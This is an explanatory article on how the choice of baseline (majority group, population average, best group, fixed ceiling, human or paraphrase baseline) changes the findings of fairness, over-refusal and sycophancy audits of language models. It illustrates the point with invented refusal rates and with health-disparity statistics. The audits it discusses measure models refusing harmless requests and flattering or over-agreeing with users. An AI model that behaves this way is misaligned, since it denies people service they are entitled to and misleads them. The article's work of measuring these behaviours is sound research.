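# How the choice of comparison baseline changes conclusions in model behaviour audits

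## What a baseline is in an audit of model behaviour

A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that writes text in reply to a prompt. A behaviour audit studies how such a model treats people: whether it gives some of them worse answers, refuses requests it should accept, or agrees with them too readily. The auditor sends the model a set of prompts, codes the answers (sorts them into categories such as "refused" and "answered"), and compares how often each category occurs. The finding is nearly always a difference between what the auditor measured and a reference point, called the baseline. A claim that a model refuses one group more often, or flatters its users too much, is meaningless unless the auditor states which other group or what level of flattery is the baseline.

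Audits of software predate language models. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a literature review, defines an algorithm audit as an empirical study that investigates a public algorithmic system for potentially problematic behaviour. Many auditors have no more access than an ordinary user. According to *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022), they write code that sends requests to a platform and collects the answers, and they publish their analysis. The practice of comparing matched cases comes from correspondence audits, in which researchers send fictitious applications and signal the applicant's race and gender through the name. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) applied that design to five language models in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, using 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage.

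*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), published on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, is a recent example of an audit that uses a baseline. In the last days before the 2026 US midterm elections, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states. Each participant's account was used to ask ChatGPT the same political questions four times, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so some gap between a memory-on and a memory-off answer would appear even if memory had no effect. The researchers therefore used the gap between two memory-off answers as their baseline.

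### What fairness, refusal and sycophancy audits count

Fairness audits count outcomes by group. The outcome can be a score, a decision or a rank. For example, Vohra and Ravikiran had each model rate an application from 1 to 5, accept or reject it, and rank it among four candidates.

Refusal audits count the requests that a model declines. Developers usually intend a model to decline to help with a crime, so auditors score harmful and harmless prompts separately. Declining a harmless prompt is called over-refusal. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a second language model labels each answer to a harmless prompt as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share of prompts with either refusal label. A single rate cannot show whether refusals affect some groups more than others. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusal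 Is Not Scored* that safety evaluations test whether a refusal was warranted, while a bias audit has to test whether refusals are spread unevenly across groups.

Coding choices affect these rates before any baseline is applied. Many auditors detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". As *EmoRSS* (2026) describes, this method counts an answer as a refusal if it opens with an apology and then helps, and it can miss a response that sympathises with the user but never addresses the request. Kashif and colleagues found that the model Llama 3.1 refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. Their original search pattern did not recognise the curly apostrophe in "can't", so it counted 20 refusals of North Korean prompts as answers and produced a ratio of 1.15. Auditors also have to decide what counts as a refusal. *Dialect vs Demographics*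 (2026) includes requests for clarification, on the ground that the user leaves without the service either way.

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or affirming a user more than the case warrants. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures several forms of it, including how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user pushes back and how often it mirrors the user's opinion on politics or philosophy. For open-ended advice, a judge model checks whether the answer validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance or accepts a premise it should have challenged. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses an "action endorsement rate", which is the share of answers that affirm what the user did, among those that take an explicit position on it. Because users are sometimes right, these measures indicate sycophancy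 only when they exceed a baseline. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test called SycoDrift, which labels each user claim for validity so that the grader can separate appropriate from inappropriate agreement.

### Disparity and the kinds of baseline

A disparity is the distance between a group's result and a stated baseline, a definition that Keppel, Pamuk and Lynch (2005), in *Methodological Issues in Measuring Health Disparities*, proposed for health statistics. It carries no judgement yet about whether the distance is unfair. Suppose a model refuses 8% of harmless requests from group B, 5% from the majority group, and 10% from all users together, because a third group fares much worse:

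- Measured from the majority group, group B's refusal rate is 3 percentage points too high.
- Measured from the average of all users, it is 2 points better than par.

Both lines are correct, and they rest on the same answers from the same model. Auditors choose among several baselines:

- A majority-group baseline is the result for the largest or socially dominant group, such as the White applicants in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit.
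- A population average is the mean of the group results, weighted by each group's share of the population.
- A best-group baseline is the result for whichever group has the most favourable outcome.
- An ideal standard is a value that someone sets by judgement or derives from a principle, such as a ceiling of 2% on refusals of harmless requests.
- A human baseline is the rate at which a stated set of people shows the same behaviour on the same items.
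- An unmarked-prompt baseline is the model's result on a prompt that mentions no group membership.
- A paraphrase baseline is the change in the model's output when the auditor rewords a prompt without changing its meaning.

Developers also often use other models as the baseline. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. A model could rank that well and still exceed a 2% limit on over-refusals, or stay within the limit and rank last.

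Most of these baselines are themselves measurements. The majority group's refusal rate comes from a sample of prompts, and another sample would give a slightly different rate, so the baseline adds its own error to the comparison. Keppel and colleagues note that an ideal standard has no sampling variation, since people set it by deliberation. People can still disagree about the values behind it. Testing more prompts would make the estimate of the majority group's rate more precise, but it would not settle whether the ceiling should be 2% or 5%.

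A human baseline can be measured, or it can follow from how the questions were selected. Cheng and colleagues report that human responses to general advice questions endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. This measured rate depends on who the humans were, in this case professional advice columnists and people who wrote top-voted replies on the forum site Reddit. For another set of questions, the human baseline is 0% by construction, because the researchers picked Reddit posts on which the community had already voted that the writer was in the wrong.

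Readers often cannot tell what kind of human baseline a report uses. *HumanVQA* (2026) covers 101 benchmark reports for models that answer questions about images. Of these, 49 give a human baseline, and only one of the 49 states a time limit for the people who took the test. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, developers should state how many people took part in the baseline and how they were recruited.

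### Counterfactual prompts

An auditor can test whether a user's gender affects a model's answers by changing "male" to "female" in a prompt, leaving everything else the same, and comparing the answers. The altered copy is a counterfactual prompt. A common summary is the flip rate, the share of prompts for which the answer changes.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that a one-word edit always changes the wording as well as the attribute, and that models react to both. Judging a flip rate on its own therefore implicitly compares it with zero, a baseline no real model would meet. To set a paraphrase baseline instead, the auditor rewords the same prompts harmlessly, changing about as many words as the gender edit did, and checks whether the gender edit flips more answers than the rewording. A simpler check is to send the identical prompt repeatedly and see how much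 the answers vary. The Princeton researchers did something close to this with their paired memory-off answers.

### The statistical terms

*A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, 2026) gives a small example that illustrates most of the vocabulary. A decision system selects 12 of 40 people in group A (30%) and 80 of 200 in group B (40%). With group B as the baseline, the disparity is −10 percentage points.

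A different sample of people would have produced a somewhat different gap. The standard error is a measure of how much the gap would vary over repeated samples. For two rates *p* from samples of size *n* it is

√( *p*_A(1 − *p*_A)/*n*_A + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)/*n*_B ) = √( 0.30 × 0.70/40 + 0.40 × 0.60/200 ) ≈ 0.080,

or 8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from −26 to +6 points. If auditors repeated the whole study many times and built an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. This one contains zero, and it also contains gaps large enough to worry anyone.

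The second term under the root is the baseline's contribution. If group B had also numbered only 40, the interval would run from −31 to +11 points. If the 40% had been a fixed target, the term would disappear and the interval would run from −24 to +4 points. This narrowing is modest because most of the error in this example comes from group A, which is small.

A p-value is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal. In Wang's example, it is roughly one in five. Auditors call a result statistically significant when the p-value falls below a threshold they set beforehand, usually 0.05. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of students, researchers, clinicians and statisticians, and found that many mistook the p-value for the probability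 that a hypothesis is true, or statistical significance for practical importance.

Multiple comparisons are a particular problem in audits, which tend to cover many groups and measures. A hundred independent tests at the 0.05 threshold would yield about five significant results even if the model had no disparities. Auditors correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons. In hiring, the models rated applications under Black names 0.047 points higher than the same applications under White names, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. That difference is significant on its own, but none of the differences is significant after correction for all 36 comparisons.

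Some audits state their results in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds of a refusal are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20% refusal rate gives odds of 0.25. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, uses the log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. A rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log-odds, while a rise from 50% to 52% adds only 0.08. Wang advises auditors to report probabilities as well, because few readers can picture log-odds.

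### Why a significant difference need not be large or unfair

With enough data, any difference becomes statistically significant, however small. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) includes this among the American Statistical Association's principles. In the Princeton election audit, turning memory on made ChatGPT's answers differ by 0.12 standard deviations more than the baseline gap (p < 0.001), which is roughly 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. The effect is very probably real, but whether a difference that small matters to a voter can't be determined from the p-value.

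Showing that a model responds differently to different groups does not establish that it is unfair. A patient's sex is sometimes relevant to a diagnosis, and a model that ignored it then would diagnose less accurately. Yang and colleagues say that their tests detect sensitivity to an attribute but do not determine whether that sensitivity is appropriate. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) separately evaluates prompts where demographic information bears on the right answer. Sycophancy audits face a similar problem. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) warns that a gap between model and human rates may come from a broader mismatch in moral judgement rather than from sycophancy.

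A non-significant result also does not show that a model is fair, since the audit may have been too small to find the difference. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), which found no disparity across 24 model configurations, recommends that auditors report the minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference their design could reliably detect. For example, an earlier study had reported a penalty of 0.067 rank positions for one group. Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking data for hiring were precise enough to exclude a penalty of that size. In lending and triage, they could rule out only penalties above 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so a penalty of 0.067 remained possible.

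## How one set of refusal rates yields four verdicts

This section uses an invented example. Four groups, A to D, make up 70%, 15%, 10% and 5% of a language model's users. Each group sends the model 1,200 harmless requests. The model refuses 72 requests from group A (6%), 96 from B (8%), 48 from C (4%) and 108 from D (9%).

Which groups the model refuses too often depends on the baseline, even though the arithmetic is correct in every case. The model refuses only D too often if the baseline is the majority group, A. It refuses B and D too often if the baseline is the average user, and A, B and D if it is the best-treated group, C. It refuses all four too often if the baseline is a ceiling of 2%. Each result counts only gaps that are statistically significant at the 5% level, without correction for multiple comparisons.

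### The contrasts and their formulas

Let *p*_g be the refusal rate of group g and *w*_g its share of users. The population average, M, is then:

M = 0.70 × 6% + 0.15 × 8% + 0.10 × 4% + 0.05 × 9% = 6.25%.

Every contrast starts from the group's rate and subtracts something:

- Majority-group contrast: *p*_g − *p*_A
- Mean contrast: *p*_g − M
- Binary contrast: *p*_g − (M − *w*_g *p*_g)/(1 − *w*_g), where the fraction is the average refusal rate of everyone outside the group
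- Best-group contrast: *p*_g − *p*_C, because C has the lowest refusal rate
- Standard contrast: *p*_g − 2%

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use one general form, a group's mean minus a target. In their audit of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, they used the average false positive rate as the target and flagged groups whose rate was more than 5 points above it. In another application, they used a fixed target of 90%. The binary contrast differs from both because each group has a different target.

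The differences, in percentage points, are:

| Group | Refusal rate | From A | From the average | From all other users | From C | From 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 0 | −0.25 | −0.83 | +2 | +4 |
| B | 8% | +2 | +1.75 | +2.06 | +4 | +6 |
| C | 4% | −2 | −2.25 | −2.50 | 0 | +2 |
| D | 9% | +3 | +2.75 | +2.89 | +5 | +7 |

Whether Groups A and C have high or low refusal rates depends on the baseline. The model refuses Group A's harmless requests slightly less often than average but more often than Group C's. It refuses Group C's least often, but still at twice the permitted rate.

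The mean contrast compares each group partly with itself, which matters most for large groups. Group A supplies 70% of the average, so its refusal rate can hardly be far from it. Freese and Johfre (2022) show in *Binary contrasts for unordered polytomous regressors* that the binary contrast always equals the mean contrast divided by 1 − *w*_g, where *w*_g is the group's weight in the average. The divisor is 0.30 for A, which more than triples the gap, and 0.95 for D, which changes it little.

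Their own example comes from a US survey in which people rated their social standing on a ten-point scale. White respondents were 0.08 points above the overall mean and Latino respondents were 0.33 below it, so the Latino gap looked about four times as large. When each group was compared with everyone outside it, the gaps were 0.25 and 0.38 points, a ratio of 1.5. Most of the apparent contrast came from the large number of White respondents in the sample.

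### Standard errors and the four verdicts

With 1,200 requests per group, the standard error of a group's refusal rate, *s* = √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* ), is 0.69 percentage points for A, 0.78 for B, 0.57 for C and 0.83 for D. Dividing a difference by its own standard error gives a z-score. A z-score beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level, as Miller (2024) sets out for model evaluations in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

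For B against A, the squared errors of the two samples add:

SE = √( 0.78² + 0.69² ) = 1.04 points, and z = 2/1.04 = 1.92.

That is just short of the threshold (p ≈ 0.055). For D the same calculation gives 3/1.07 = 2.79, so D is the only group the model refuses significantly more often than A.

The comparison with the average is harder, because B's requests are on both sides of the subtraction. If chance pushed B's measured rate up, it pushed the average up a little too. The way around this is to rewrite the difference so that each group's rate appears only once:

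*p*_B − M = (1 − *w*_B) *p*_B − *w*_A *p*_A − *w*_C *p*_C − *w*_D *p*_D.

The four samples are independent, so their squared errors add again, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient:

SE² = 0.85² × *s*_B² + 0.70² × *s*_A² + 0.10² × *s*_C² + 0.05² × *s*_D²
= 0.443 + 0.230 + 0.003 + 0.002 = 0.678.

The standard error is therefore 0.82 points, and z = 1.75/0.82 = 2.12. (The calculation treats the user shares as known. If the auditor had to estimate them from a survey, the error would be larger.)

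SE² also equals *s*_M² + (1 − 2*w*_B) *s*_B², where *s*_M is the standard error of the average. The term −2*w*_B *s*_B² removes the error that B and the average share. NAEP's *t Test for Partly Overlapping Groups* (2009) gives a formula of this form for comparing a state's school test results with national results that include them. Madansky's *Part-Whole Comparisons of Means* derives both versions and shows that they are algebraically equal. Omitting the shared-error term would give a standard error of 0.93 and a z-score of 1.88, and B would drop off the list.

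B differs significantly from the average but not from A, even though its gap from the average is smaller. The gap is an eighth smaller (1.75 points rather than 2), but the standard error is a fifth smaller (0.82 rather than 1.04). The average is a steadier baseline than any one group's rate, partly because it pools four samples and partly because it includes B's rate and so moves with it.

The binary contrast doesn't need a separate test, because switching to it from the mean contrast divides the gap and its standard error by the same number, which leaves the z-score at 2.12.

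Against C, B's gap of 4 points has a standard error of 0.97, which gives z = 4.14. Against the fixed 2% ceiling, only the group's own error counts, and even C's excess of 2 points is significant (2/0.57 = 3.54). The full set of z-scores is:

| Group | Against A | Against the average | Against C | Against 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | −1.01 | 2.25 | 5.83 |
| B | 1.92 | 2.12 | 4.14 | 7.66 |
| C | −2.25 | −3.17 | – | 3.54 |
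| D | 2.79 | 2.96 | 4.99 | 8.47 |
| Refused significantly more | D | B, D | A, B, D | A, B, C, D |

The differences in the column for C are probably somewhat too large, because the auditor picked C as the baseline after seeing the results, and the lowest of four measured rates tends to be low partly by luck. A z-score of 4.14 is high enough to remain significant after allowing for this, but group A's 2.25 may not be.

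All of these figures also assume that the 4,800 requests are independent. The auditor could instead have used counterfactual prompts, sending one set of 1,200 requests in four versions, one per group. The model would refuse some requests regardless of group, so the results for two groups would be correlated. Miller's formula for paired data subtracts a term for this correlation from the squared standard error. In the comparison of B with A, a correlation of 0.04 would be enough to raise z above 1.96. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general because it adds statistical power without requiring more data.

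Dependence between requests can also make standard errors too small. If the auditor had generated each group's requests from a few dozen templates, the 1,200 requests would carry less information than 1,200 unrelated ones. On one reading-comprehension test, where many questions concern the same passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the standard errors here were 40% too small, every z-score would shrink to 0.6 of its value. No group would then differ significantly from A or from the average, but B and D would still exceed C, and all four groups would still exceed the ceiling.

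### What stays fixed and what changes

The group rates are the same under every baseline, and so are the six gaps between pairs of groups:

| Pair | Gap (points) | z |
|---|---|---|
| D and C | 5 | 4.99 |
| B and C | 4 | 4.14 |
| D and A | 3 | 2.79 |
| A and C | 2 | 2.25 |
| B and A | 2 | 1.92 |
| D and B | 1 | 0.88 |

By picking a reference group, an auditor chooses which three of these six gaps to print and test. With A as the baseline, the results omit the largest gap, between D and C. Neither the majority-group baseline nor the best-group baseline leads to a test of D against B, so a reader who learns that the model refuses D, but not B, significantly more often than A may conclude that it treats D worse than B. The data give very little support for that conclusion, since the gap is 1 point and z is 0.88.

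Johfre and Freese (2021), in *Reconsidering the Reference Category*, make this point about regression tables in the social sciences. The choice of reference group doesn't affect the underlying estimates, and a reader can recover any missing gap by subtraction, but usually not its standard error. Suppose an audit report prints only the comparisons with A, with D at +3 points (standard error 1.07) and C at −2 points (standard error 0.89). The gap between D and C is 5 points. Combining the two printed errors as if they were independent gives a standard error of 1.39, but the correct figure is 1.00, because A's error is in both comparisons and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The reader could calculate the correct figure from the four refusal counts and the sample sizes.

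Johfre and Freese also checked which reference groups researchers use. Of 132 tables with a race variable in two leading journals, 92% used a reference group that included White people, and half did not state the reference group. Johfre and Freese suspect that many researchers were following habit.

### How user shares move the average

Suppose that many new users join from group B, so that A's share falls to 40% and B's rises to 45%, while C and D stay at 10% and 5%. The model has not changed, and it refuses each group exactly as often as before. The population average is now

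0.40 × 6% + 0.45 × 8% + 0.10 × 4% + 0.05 × 9% = 6.85%.

B's gap from the average shrinks from 1.75 points to 1.15. Anyone tracking this gap each quarter would see it fall by a third and might credit the developer with an improvement. But the model still refuses 8% of harmless requests from B's users, and B's share of all users has tripled. Keppel and colleagues warn of this problem in health statistics, where it can be hard to tell whether a change in the total rate comes from the groups' own rates or from the mix of people.

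The disparity now looks smaller, but the significance test makes the evidence for it look stronger, even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. B makes up almost half of the average, so chance errors in B's rate largely cancel. The standard error drops from 0.82 to 0.52, and z rises from 2.12 to 2.23.

The binary contrast is steadier in this case. B's gap from all other users goes from 2.06 points to 2.09, because the mix of people outside B has hardly changed. But if the newcomers had joined C instead, bringing A and C to 40% each, this gap would have risen to 2.76. Only the comparisons with A, C and the ceiling do not depend on user shares.

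Auditors can also change the weights without noticing, by accepting a software default. This audit took equal samples from unequal groups, so the unweighted refusal rate over all 4,800 requests is 6.75%, not 6.25%. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, can report an overall figure alongside the results for each group. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* explains that this figure is either the result over all samples or the mean of the group results. Here both settings give 6.75%, since neither accounts for how many users each group has. Against a baseline of 6.75%, B's gap is 1.25 points with a z-score of 1.89, and only D remains significantly higher.

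Fairlearn, a software library for fairness audits, lets users choose the baseline. Its difference function returns either the largest gap between any two groups, which is 5 points here, or the largest gap between a group and the overall figure. If the overall figure is the unweighted average of 6.75%, the second option returns 2.75 points, which is the gap for C, the best-treated group. If it is the user-weighted average of 6.25%, the function also returns 2.75 points, but for D. The two results look identical because the function returns an absolute value.

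### Differences, ratios, refusals and answers

The gaps so far have been absolute differences in percentage points. A relative measure divides by the baseline instead. D's refusal rate of 9% is 5 points above C's 4%, or 9/4 = 2.25 times as high. As a percentage difference, D's rate is (9 − 4)/4 × 100 = 125% higher.

Expressing a gap as a percentage of the baseline makes the choice of baseline matter more, because the baseline then determines both the gap and the number it is divided by. D's refusal rate is 44% above the average, 50% above A's, 125% above C's and 350% above the 2% ceiling. The absolute gaps vary much less, from 2.75 to 7 percentage points.

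A relative measure also depends on whether the auditor counts refusals or answers. The model answers 91% of D's requests and 96% of C's. The absolute gap is still 5 points, with the sign reversed, but the ratio is now 91/96 = 0.95. From the same 2,400 requests, an auditor could therefore report that users in D are more than twice as likely to be refused or that they get an answer 5% less often.

Whether an audit compares refusals or answers can decide whether a model passes. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes an audit toolkit that divides each group's rate by that of a reference group. The user may choose the largest group, the group with the lowest rate or a historically favoured group as the reference. The user also sets the range of ratios that counts as fair, for instance 0.8 to 1.25, which follows the four-fifths rule from US employment law. With A as the reference,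 the refusal ratios for B (1.33), C (0.67) and D (1.50) all fall outside that range. If the audit compares answer rates instead, every group passes whichever group is the reference, since the most extreme ratio is D's 0.95 against C.

The choice of baseline can also change whether a gap appears to widen or narrow over time. Keppel and colleagues compared the shares of non-Hispanic White and Hispanic women in the US who had had a recent mammogram. Between 1990 and 1998 the absolute gap barely changed, from 7.5 to 7.8 points. As a percentage of the Hispanic rate, the gap narrowed from 16.6% to 13.0% when measured by women who had had a recent mammogram, but widened from 13.7% to 19.6% when measured by women who had not. Screening had become more common in both groups, which increased the denominator in the first comparison and decreased it in the second.

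Absolute and relative measures of a gap can change differently even when both use the same outcome. Between 1990 and 2000, the gap in mortality between infants of non-Hispanic Black mothers and infants of Asian or Pacific Islander mothers, the group with the lowest rate, fell from 10.3 to 8.7 deaths per 1,000 births. But it rose from 156% to 178% as a percentage of the lower rate. Developers who reduce over-refusal should expect similar discrepancies. If an update halved all four refusal rates in the invented audit, the gap between D and C would fall from 5 points to 2.5, but D's users would still be 2.25 times as likely to be refused.

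Keppel and colleagues advise analysts to report both absolute and relative measures, and to count adverse events whenever they compare relative gaps across different indicators. In a refusal audit, the adverse event is a refusal. Counting refusals suits studies of over-refusal because most models answer the great majority of harmless requests, so a ratio of answer rates will almost always be close to 1. But a ratio of refusal rates is incomplete without the difference between them. Rates of 0.09% and 0.04% have the same ratio, 2.25, as rates of 9% and 4%, but in 10,000 requests they would mean 5 extra refusals instead of 500.

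## What public statistics teach about choosing a reference point

Health statisticians have argued about baselines since at least the early 2000s. Healthy People 2010, a US government programme of ten-year health goals, aimed to eliminate health disparities, so officials had to choose a baseline for measuring them. In a 2005 report for the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), Keppel and colleagues compared the options and drew up eleven guidelines. The first is to name the reference point, their term for a baseline, and explain the choice. Keppel and colleagues do not recommend any one reference point for all purposes.

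### Five baselines for infant mortality

Keppel and colleagues measured the infant mortality of five groups in the United States in 2000 from five baselines. The figures are deaths per 1,000 live births, by the mother's race and Hispanic origin:

| Mother's group | Rate | From the best group (4.9) | From the largest group (5.7) | From the target (4.5) | From the total population (6.9) | From the unweighted mean (7.6) |
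|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic Black | 13.6 | +8.7 | +7.9 | +9.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 8.3 | +3.4 | +2.6 | +3.8 | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Non-Hispanic White | 5.7 | +0.8 | 0 | +1.2 | −1.2 | −1.9 |
| Hispanic | 5.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +1.1 | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 4.9 | 0 | −0.8 | +0.4 | −2.0 | −2.7 |

For three of the five groups, the baseline determines whether the gap is positive or negative. Infants of White mothers, for example, died less often than the average infant but more often than infants of Asian or Pacific Islander mothers. The Black and American Indian rates are above every baseline, but the size of the American Indian gap depends much more on which baseline is used. It varies more than fivefold, from 0.7 to 3.8, while the largest Black gap is about one and a half times the smallest.

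Each baseline has merits and faults:

- The largest group usually has the most stable rate. White mothers accounted for 59% of these births, and the standard error of their rate is about a third of that for Asian or Pacific Islander mothers. But smaller groups often do better than the largest one, as two do here.
- Measuring from the best group puts all the differences in the same direction, which makes them easy to compare. However, the best group can change from year to year or place to place, and it may be so small that its rate is unreliable.
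- The unweighted mean gives every group the same influence, so one extreme rate can shift it a lot. Without the Black rate, the mean in this table would be 6.1 instead of 7.6, and the American Indian gap would be 2.2 instead of 0.7.
- The total population rate is more stable than any of these. It is also the same whether the analyst divides people by race, sex or income. Its weakness is that it moves when the mix of people changes, as it did in the invented refusal audit when new users joined.
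- A target can stay fixed for years. If officials set the targets for two health indicators by different criteria, though, the gaps from those targets are hard to compare. A developer who set a strict ceiling for over-refusal and a lenient one for sycophancy would have the same problem.

A fixed target also helps anyone tracking model updates avoid mistaking worse service for an improvement. Suppose an update to the model in the invented audit raised group C's refusal rate from 4% to 6% and changed nothing else. No user would be better off, yet the groups' average distance from the population average would fall from 1.75 to 1.25 points, and their average distance from the best group would fall from 2.75 to 1.25 points. Only the average excess over the 2% ceiling would rise, from 4.75 to 5.25 points.

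### Why Maine can look more unequal than Mississippi

A single figure for a whole set of groups is convenient for comparing places, years or models. One such figure is the mean deviation, which is the average distance between each group and the baseline, ignoring the sign. Keppel and colleagues calculated it for Maine and Mississippi, using the percentage of mothers in each of five racial and ethnic groups who received no prenatal care in the first three months of pregnancy in 1997–99. The gap between the highest and lowest group rates was nearly identical in the two states, and White mothers had the lowest rate in both.

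| Baseline | Its value in Maine | Its value in Mississippi | Mean deviation in Maine | Mean deviation in Mississippi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best group | 10.5% | 10.6% | 8.0 | 10.8 |
| Unweighted mean | 18.5% | 21.4% | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| State total | 11.0% | 19.3% | 7.7 | 5.7 |

Mississippi is more unequal than Maine when the analyst measures from the best group, but less unequal when the analyst measures from the state total. The reversal is starker in relative terms. The mean deviation is 102% of the best group's rate in Mississippi and 76% in Maine, but 30% of the state total in Mississippi and 70% in Maine.

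Switching the baseline from the best group's rate to the state total changes little in Maine because White mothers, the group with the best rate, accounted for 95% of births. The total is therefore only half a point above their rate. The other four groups' rates are on average 10 points from the White rate and 9.5 points from the total.

In Mississippi, White mothers accounted for 53% of births and Black mothers, who had the highest rate, for 43%. The state total is therefore 8.7 points above the White rate and much closer to the rates of the other four groups, which are on average 13.5 points from the White rate but only about 5 points from the total. Switching the baseline from the White rate to the total adds 8.7 points to the sum of the distances for the White group, but removes much more for the other four. Maine looks more unequal on this measure because so few of its mothers belong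 to minority groups.

The reversal disappears if the analyst weights each group's deviation by its share of births. Mississippi is then far more unequal than Maine, whether the baseline is the best group (8.4 against 0.5) or the total (9.0 against 0.9). But weighting can hide a small group's disadvantage. American Indian mothers in Maine were the most likely to go without early care, yet their rate barely affects the weighted figure because they accounted for less than 1% of births.

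Keppel and colleagues see a case for both methods. An unweighted measure treats each group as equally important, while a weighted one reflects how many people a disparity affects. They are warier of mixing the two. The reversal came about because the deviations were unweighted but were measured from the state total, which is a weighted average. With either method, the guidelines advise reading a summary figure together with the group rates behind it.

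The same reversal can happen with language models. In the invented audit, the mean deviation from the population average is 1.75 points. If the developer also offered the model in a country where 75% of users belong to group C, 10% each to A and B, and 5% to D, the population average there would be 4.85% and the mean deviation would be 2.33 points. The model would look a third more unequal in the second country, even though it refuses each group at the same rate in both.

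For groups with a natural order, such as income bands, Keppel and colleagues describe the slope index of inequality, which needs no reference group. The analyst ranks the population from poorest to richest and fits a straight line to the groups' rates, giving larger groups more weight. The index is the difference between the two ends of the line. In one invented population, the share of people in poor or fair health falls as income rises, from 30% in the poorest band to 20%, 15% and 5%, and the index is −22 points. If the two richest bands swap rates, the index shrinks to −10, although an unweighted mean deviation would not change. An audit of answers by users' age or education could use the same method. The index still depends on the size of each band, so a change in the mix of users would affect it.

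### Equity and equality

The appropriate baseline depends partly on what the analyst means by a disparity. Pearcy and Keppel (2002), in *What do we really mean by disparity?*, distinguish between equity and equality. Under equity, every group should reach a certain rate, so the analyst measures from the best group or from a target. Under equality, the analyst asks how much the groups differ from one another, and measures from the average of the group rates or from the total population.

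*Measuring reduction in disparity among several rates* explains that disparities are larger when measured from an equity baseline, such as the best group rate or a target, because that baseline usually lies at the edge of the distribution of group rates, while an average lies near the middle. In 1991, tuberculosis rates in five US groups ranged from 4.1 cases per 100,000 for White people to 41.9 for Asians and Pacific Islanders. The mean deviation was 24.2 from the best group rate and 10.8 from the mean of the group rates, though some of that difference arises because the first figure leaves the reference group out of the average. As a percentage of the baseline, disparity was 595% from the best group rate and 46% from the mean. The trend also depended on the baseline, since by 2001 the first percentage had grown by 46% and the second by 12%.

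An equity baseline does not always give the larger figure, because a target can be lenient. Healthy People 2030 has a target of 12.8 suicides per 100,000 people. According to *Measuring Progress Toward Target Attainment and the Elimination of Health Disparities* (Huang, Uribe and Talih, 2024), five of seven racial and ethnic groups had already met that target in 2018, so they had no shortfall when measured from it.

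Audits of language models use both readings. A 2% ceiling on over-refusal is an equity baseline, since every user should get an answer to almost every harmless request, regardless of how the model treats other people. Auditors who swap the names on loan applications usually use the equality reading, because no approval rate is obviously correct. They check only whether the rate differs between names.

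### The case against using dominant groups by default

Many researchers outside public health never consciously choose a baseline. A standard regression model with a variable such as race leaves out one category, and each coefficient is the difference between another category and the omitted one. In Johfre and Freese's survey of journal tables, 92% of the race tables had White people in the reference group. Men were the reference in 76% of the 230 tables with a gender variable, and 79% of those 230 tables did not name the reference group. If a table had a row labelled "female" without explanation, Johfre and Freese had to assume that the comparison was with men.

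They illustrate the effect of the choice with the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey in which people rate their own social position from 1 to 10. These are the differences for 2012 to 2016, with an asterisk where p < 0.001:

| Respondents | From Latinx respondents | From the overall mean | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.297 | −0.078 | −0.081 |
| Black | 0.380* | 0.005 | 0.006 |
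| Latinx | 0 | −0.375* | −0.445* |
| Native American | 0.138 | −0.236 | −0.239 |
| White | 0.474* | 0.099* | 0.280* |

Black respondents rated their social position significantly higher than Latinx respondents did, but almost exactly at the overall mean. The first column uses Latinx respondents, the group with the lowest ratings, as its baseline, so someone who saw only that column might conclude that Black respondents had an unusually high opinion of their social position.

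One of Johfre and Freese's two objections to using a dominant group as the default is that it presents that group as normal and everyone else as a deviation. They cite a study by Chestnut and Markman, in which reading that girls are as good as boys at maths strengthened gender stereotypes, apparently because the sentence treats boys as the standard. The study did not test whether the omitted category in a regression table affects readers in the same way.

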